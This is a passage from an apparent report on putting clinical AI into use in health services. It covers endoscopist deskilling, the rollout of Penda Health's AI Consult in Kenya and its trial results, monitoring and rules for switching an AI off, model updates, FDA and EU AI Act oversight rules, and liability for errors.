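The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. They argue that clinicians may reasonably shift their effort to other parts of the job, as people did with calculators, as long as they can still cope when the AI fails.

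Occasionally practising without AI would add little risk for patients. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points and endoscopists work without it for one colonoscopy in ten, they would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000, and most of those adenomas would be small. But nobody has shown that this practice preserves skill, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. Endoscopists in that study did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the decline, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it.

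Another proposal is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The trials with veterinary radiologists and GPT-4 tested how this affects accuracy, but not whether it preserves unaided skill over months. It is also hard to do in colonoscopy, because the AI's box appears almost as soon as the polyp does. Software could delay the box by a few seconds to give the endoscopist a chance to find the polyp first.

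The evidence on feedback has a similar gap. The review by Berger and colleagues suggested that feedback may help people judge when to trust an AI, but that is a different skill from finding a polyp without one. Wang and Baiocchi propose realistic practice before clinicians use an AI on patients and regular refresher sessions afterward, but these also need testing.

The decision whether to use AI is hardest for trainees. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving them priority because trainees' detection improved most while they used AI, but trainees also have the most left to learn. Training programmes could randomly assign new endoscopists to learn with or without AI, then compare the two groups' first few hundred unaided colonoscopies.

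## What a health service has to put in place

A health service, like a training programme, has to choose a comparison group before it switches an AI on, because once everyone is using the AI there is nobody left to compare them with.

Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, took most of the necessary steps with AI Consult before the randomised trial there began. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong along the way, which makes it useful to other services.

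### A defined task and a person to respond

A service first has to decide which patients and which decision the AI is for, who receives its output, and what that person should do and how soon. For sepsis, the AI might alert the duty doctor, who examines the patient within half an hour. Managers can check whether this happened, which they couldn't do if the plan were only to "improve sepsis care".

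Penda wanted to catch mistakes during the visit, while the clinical officer could still correct them. Its developers first considered having the model check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient already and found it awkward to take back. The final version checks each section of the notes, such as the diagnosis, as soon as the clinician finishes it. When a task is badly defined, correct advice often arrives too late to be used.

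A service should also ask whether simpler software would be enough. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced rule-based reminders and other quality measures, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. Penda turned to an LLM because the rules covered only some common conditions.

### Evidence to demand before buying

In April 2026, Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto argued in *Nature Medicine* that too few researchers have tested whether medical AI benefits patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they say that most studies measure accuracy on past or carefully controlled data, and that research funding may reward novelty and high scores over proof of benefit. They call for more randomised trials and other prospective studies, measurement of outcomes that matter to patients, monitoring after launch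 and better reporting. Evidence of benefit is scarcest for the newest tools. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, Topol contrasts the many randomised trials of AI that reads medical images with the lack of evidence for generative AI.

Wiens and Goldenberg are right about the gap in evidence, but a single hospital can rarely run a trial large enough to fill it. The Kenyan researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to study deaths and hospital admissions. It is more realistic to expect the developer or a public funder to pay for a large trial when a product is claimed to improve patients' health, and to accept weaker evidence when it is claimed only to save time.

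Two reporting guidelines help buyers judge the studies a seller offers. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in which clinicians use the AI with real patients. Researchers following it should report who the users were, how often they disagreed with the AI and why, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, whose reports should include the version of the AI, how it handled poor-quality data, what skills its users needed and how its output affected decisions. For studies of LLMs, McKinney and colleagues also recommend the TRIPOD-LLM checklist.

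A complete checklist shows that researchers disclosed what they did, but it doesn't show that the product works. An older review of 41 randomised trials, summarised in AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials*, found that none followed every CONSORT-AI recommendation and that most had not enrolled patients from under-represented minorities.

| Ask the seller for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Results from clinicians treating real patients | Only scores on exam questions or old records |
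| A randomised trial, if the product promises healthier patients | Only a before-and-after comparison |
| The version tested and the version on sale | The seller cannot identify them |
| How often clinicians followed right and wrong advice | Only a satisfaction survey |
| Results for each main patient group, with patient numbers | One overall figure |

### A test on local patients

The service then runs the software on its own past cases. McKinney and colleagues recommend taking consecutive patients, so that the test includes unclear cases as well as textbook ones. The service should give the software only the information staff had at the time, leaving out, for example, antibiotics they ordered later.

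Another recommendation is to decide in advance to check results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. These checks need more patients than many services expect. Suppose a sepsis model flags 40 of 50 cases among 1,000 patients, but only two of the five cases in a minority group. Its sensitivity is 80% overall and 40% in that group, but five cases are so few that the group's true figure could lie between about 5% and 85%. Estimating a sensitivity near 80% to within ten points takes about 60 cases, or 1,200 patients from that group if 5% of them develop sepsis. The service may have to search several years of records to find them.

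If a group is too small even for that, the service should tell clinicians that nobody knows how well the AI works for those patients.

### The silent run

The next step is a silent run on live cases, which shows whether data arrive on time and how many alerts the software would send. The run has failed if the software would send more alerts than the responder could handle, or if it often lacks information it needs.

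AI Consult has a shadow mode, which logs alerts without showing them to the clinician. Penda used it for the comparison group during the launch to see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died. The software had logged several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

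Nobody can know whether the alerts would have saved this patient. But before a silent run starts, a service should decide whether someone will read the most serious alerts as they come in, and when that person should intervene. Intervening slightly weakens the comparison, but that seems justified if a patient is in danger.

### A limited launch

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda treated the first month as a trial period, when it trained staff and kept changing the software. AI Consult used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it was fast.

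Testing before and during the launch led to several changes in the alerts:

- Only red alerts interrupt the clinician. A yellow alert appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- A green tick shows that the check has finished. Without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way.
- Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but most gaps in the patient's history do not, because those alerts were too frequent.
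- Dismissing one red alert no longer starts another check. In testing, this had trapped clinicians in a series of pop-ups.

Penda's staff discovered another problem only when they watched clinicians at work. Answers had become too slow to be useful because many people were using the software at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

Penda tracked use by calculating a "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35% to 40% among clinicians with AI Consult, about the same as in the comparison group. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so clinicians were missing or ignoring useful advice, which Penda could not have learned by counting logins or alerts.

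From March, Penda coached the clinicians who had AI Consult. A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use it, and managers presented real cases in which an alert had improved care. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient left, so coaches asked them to write them during the visit. Each clinician also received their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues'. Many were surprised by their ranking. The overall rate fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% without it, though the rates of the clinicians who had the highest ones rose again towards the end.

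A target like this carries some risk because a clinician can clear a red alert by following bad advice, or by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. A service should therefore also review a sample of the cleared alerts.

### Measurement against a comparison group

The study covered nearly 40,000 visits up to 18 April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much rarer errors were in the AI group, with 95% confidence intervals.

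| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

After coaching began, raters found diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% of visits without it. They found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with it and 57% without it. That is a worthwhile improvement, but treatment errors were still common with AI Consult.

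Because clinicians were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the comparison group had neither the software nor the coaching, so the results show their combined effect. We also can't tell from the results how much the coaching added, because by March the software had improved and clinicians had a month's practice.

The physician raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones. By the end, a typical note had 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. When LLMs rated the notes instead, the measured drop in treatment errors was larger, at between 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that an LLM would rate well. The physician raters also agreed only modestly with one another about which visits contained errors. OpenAI paid for the study, selected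 the raters and took part in the analysis.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without AI were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only about 39% of patients, so this is weak evidence for or against a benefit. The later randomised trial also found no clear benefit. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, which would add more than an hour to the day of a clinician who sees 20 patients.

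A health service also needs to choose carefully which outcomes it uses to judge AI. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got what they wanted. A clinic that judged AI by how few patients went elsewhere might therefore reward inappropriate prescribing.

### Monitoring and a rule for switching off

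An AI that works at launch can get worse when the patients, the equipment or the way staff record information changes. A service should keep tracking the number of alerts, the share that staff act on, the cases the AI misses and the results for each patient group. It should also decide in advance what would make it switch the AI off, because people who have invested in a system tend to find reasons to keep it.

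A rule for when to switch off an AI model should allow for chance variation in its results. Suppose a hospital has 40 sepsis cases a month and expects its model to catch 80% of them. If the hospital switches the model off after any month below 70%, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once a year even if the model's underlying detection rate is still 80%. If it instead investigates after one such month and switches the model off after two in a row, the chance of a needless shutdown falls to about 2% a year. If the detection rate really fell to 60%, the second rule would still shut the model down within the first two months about three-quarters of the time. A single event that seriously harms a patient should be enough to suspend the AI while staff investigate.

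Successful alerts can make an AI look worse. If a nurse responds to a warning and prevents the patient from deteriorating, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. One solution is to silence the alerts for a small random share of patients, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

Penda also used its existing system for reporting safety problems. Staff filed 12 reports during the study, seven of them in the AI group. Reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm, but they found three in which it missed a problem, including a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Such reports are useful but include only the harm that someone notices. A health service also needs monitoring that finds problems before a patient's family complains.

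### When the model changes

Developers often replace a model within months, while a trial can take years. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version, which the developer does not update during the study. The result then applies to that version, but a hospital may be buying a different one.

A newer model will usually be more accurate, but it can make mistakes that the old one did not. Suppose the old model catches 80 of 100 dangerous prescriptions and the new one catches 88, but misses five of the original 80. Clinicians who have come to expect a warning about those five may no longer check for them. A new model may also give more alerts or more persuasive explanations, which changes how clinicians respond.

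The earlier trial showed that clinicians can work with this kind of tool and tested whether acting on its advice helps patients. Those findings are still relevant, so the service does not need to repeat the whole trial. It can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, have clinicians review the cases where the two disagree, and then run the new version silently for a few weeks. If reviewers find no new dangerous errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so it makes sense to monitor more closely after the switch.

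AI Consult's design makes it easy to replace one LLM with another, so a small technical change can alter the advice in every consultation. A purchase contract should require the seller to announce updates in advance and let the health service keep the old version while it tests the new one.

### US rules on decision support

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software has to meet:

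- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG.
- It uses medical information such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives a clinician recommendations and does not replace or direct the clinician's judgement.
- The clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

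The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how they developed and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing information. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that estimates long-term risk of heart disease from routine measurements can therefore fall outside device regulation, but sepsis alarms and software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours are still regulated as devices.

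A tool like AI Consult might fall on both sides of this line, because a warning about a baby's low oxygen is urgent but a comment on an unnecessary antibiotic is not. General-purpose LLMs may also fail to meet the requirement to describe their data, because their developers often do not disclose the training data.

The FDA's 2026 guidance is more permissive than the previous version. The agency says it does not intend to enforce device rules when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) notes that companies can therefore sell more products without FDA review. Handler adds that this leaves developers and health systems with more of the responsibility for safety.

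The test depends on what clinicians are able to review, regardless of what they do in practice. Physicians in the CORA study could read the cited passages and still abandoned correct answers. A hospital should therefore not treat an exemption as evidence that its staff will catch the software's mistakes.

### The EU's human oversight duty

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives this job to a junior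 doctor with no time or power to overrule the AI would not meet this standard.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the standards was ready by October 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated that month, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review confirms that these products include medical devices. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed separately in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients. The EU's existing rules on medical devices apply in the meantime.

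The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where other product laws give equal protection. It softens a general duty on staff training, so organisations now have to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act places too much responsibility for automation bias on developers, neglects how design and working conditions cause it, and will be hard to enforce in this area. The trial of planted errors in Pakistan also suggested that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

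### Who answers for an error

Courts have decided few cases about clinicians and modern AI, so clinicians' liability depends mostly on the ordinary law of negligence. US courts usually ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the clinician did (*Bolam*, 1957) and whether that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997).

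By these standards, a doctor can be liable whether they follow AI advice or reject it. A doctor who follows a recommendation to prescribe penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy is likely to be liable, because a competent doctor would have checked. If the advice was correct and the doctor rejected it, they are liable if the rejection was unreasonable and harmed the patient, and the software's records may prove that it gave the advice.

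The law may also encourage doctors to rely too little on AI. While few doctors use AI, a doctor who ignores its advice and follows standard practice is fairly safe in court, even if the AI was right. That will change if consulting AI becomes standard practice.

Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and they can be negligent themselves if they install software badly or ignore signs that it is failing. Patients may also sue the developer. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks many such claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices go through a less demanding review, and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left patients much more room to sue over those. In the EU, a 2024 directive covering products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 makes clear that software is a product whose maker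 can be liable without proof of negligence.

A death during Penda's first month with AI Consult shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. A baby arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the software generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. The clinician would be most responsible if they saw the alerts and dismissed them without good reason, but if the alerts never appeared on the screen, Penda and its software supplier would have to explain why. Korom and colleagues could not tell which had happened, because red alerts did not yet display reliably and the software did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them. A service needs that record from the first day, along with the model version, the exact advice and the clinician's reason for rejecting it.
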